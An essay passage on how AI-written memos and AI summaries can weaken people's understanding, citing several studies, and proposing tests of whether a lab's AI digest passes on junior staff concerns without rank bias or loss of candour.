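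Experiments suggest that people understand a text less well when they let a model write it. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from their own essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, and no decisions depended on the essays. But an executive who asks the evaluator why the model needs 48 passes is relying on her to know her memo at least well enough to quote from it.

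An Anthropic study from January 2026, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested understanding more directly. Fifty-two software engineers, most of them junior, completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them and then took a quiz. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without one averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, which could have been chance. Engineers who asked it to explain things did well, while those who handed it the work mostly scored below 40%. The task was coding and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about long-term effects or memos.

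Having a model read the documents creates a similar problem. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported in 2025 on experiments with more than 10,000 participants. The participants looked up everyday subjects, such as how to start a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read a model's summary wrote shorter advice with fewer facts than those who had followed web links, even when both groups had seen the same facts. An executive who has read only the digest may know there is a problem with the test but not know enough to question the head of testing about it.

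The evaluator can still use a model's help. A full memo might take her 25 hours, and a model could be the good editor that a weak writer needs. She should work out her claim, her numbers and the result that would change her mind before she opens the chat window, and then ask the model to find gaps and shorten sentences. If it writes "perhaps a 5% chance" for her, the executives will mistake the model's guess for the judgment of someone who read the answers.

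Readers can't see which of these happened. Reese Wong points out in *Workplace AI has a visibility problem. Here's how to fix it* that colleagues get a polished recommendation while the sources, assumptions and remaining doubts stay in a private chat. A chair could check by asking the author to explain, without looking at the memo, what would make the recommendation wrong, since an author who has done the thinking can answer in a minute.

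### Testing the digest

A lab could check with little effort whether its digest conveys concerns from junior staff. It could take 200 old posts that raised a doubt about a test or a launch and rerun the digest for the days they appeared. For each post, someone would record whether the digest included it and, if so, whether the summary kept the claim, the request, the deadline and the author's confidence.

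The lab could then rerun the same days, changing only the name and title on each junior author's post to those of a senior person. If the digest includes 60% of these posts under senior names and 50% under junior ones, rank is probably affecting the selection, since a ten-point gap would seldom arise by chance with 200 posts. A human editor could not take this test fairly, because they would remember the posts from the first round.

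Including a concern in the digest is only useful if somebody acts on it. To test this, the lab could switch the digest off in randomly chosen weeks and compare how long a concern waits for its first reply from someone with the power to decide. It could also ask a few executives each Friday what the most serious open objection is and what its author wants. If they can name the subject but not the request, the digest's lines are too short.

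A lab could measure candour by adding the model to a random half of its discussion channels and counting the doubts and half-formed questions that people post in each half over two months. Some loss of candour would be tolerable. For example, if staff post 30 concerns a month and executives notice six of them unaided, a digest that catches 60% would help executives notice more than six as long as staff still posted at least 11. But the first concerns to disappear would probably be tentative ones from junior people, like the evaluator's six answers out of twenty, so the lab should count those separately.
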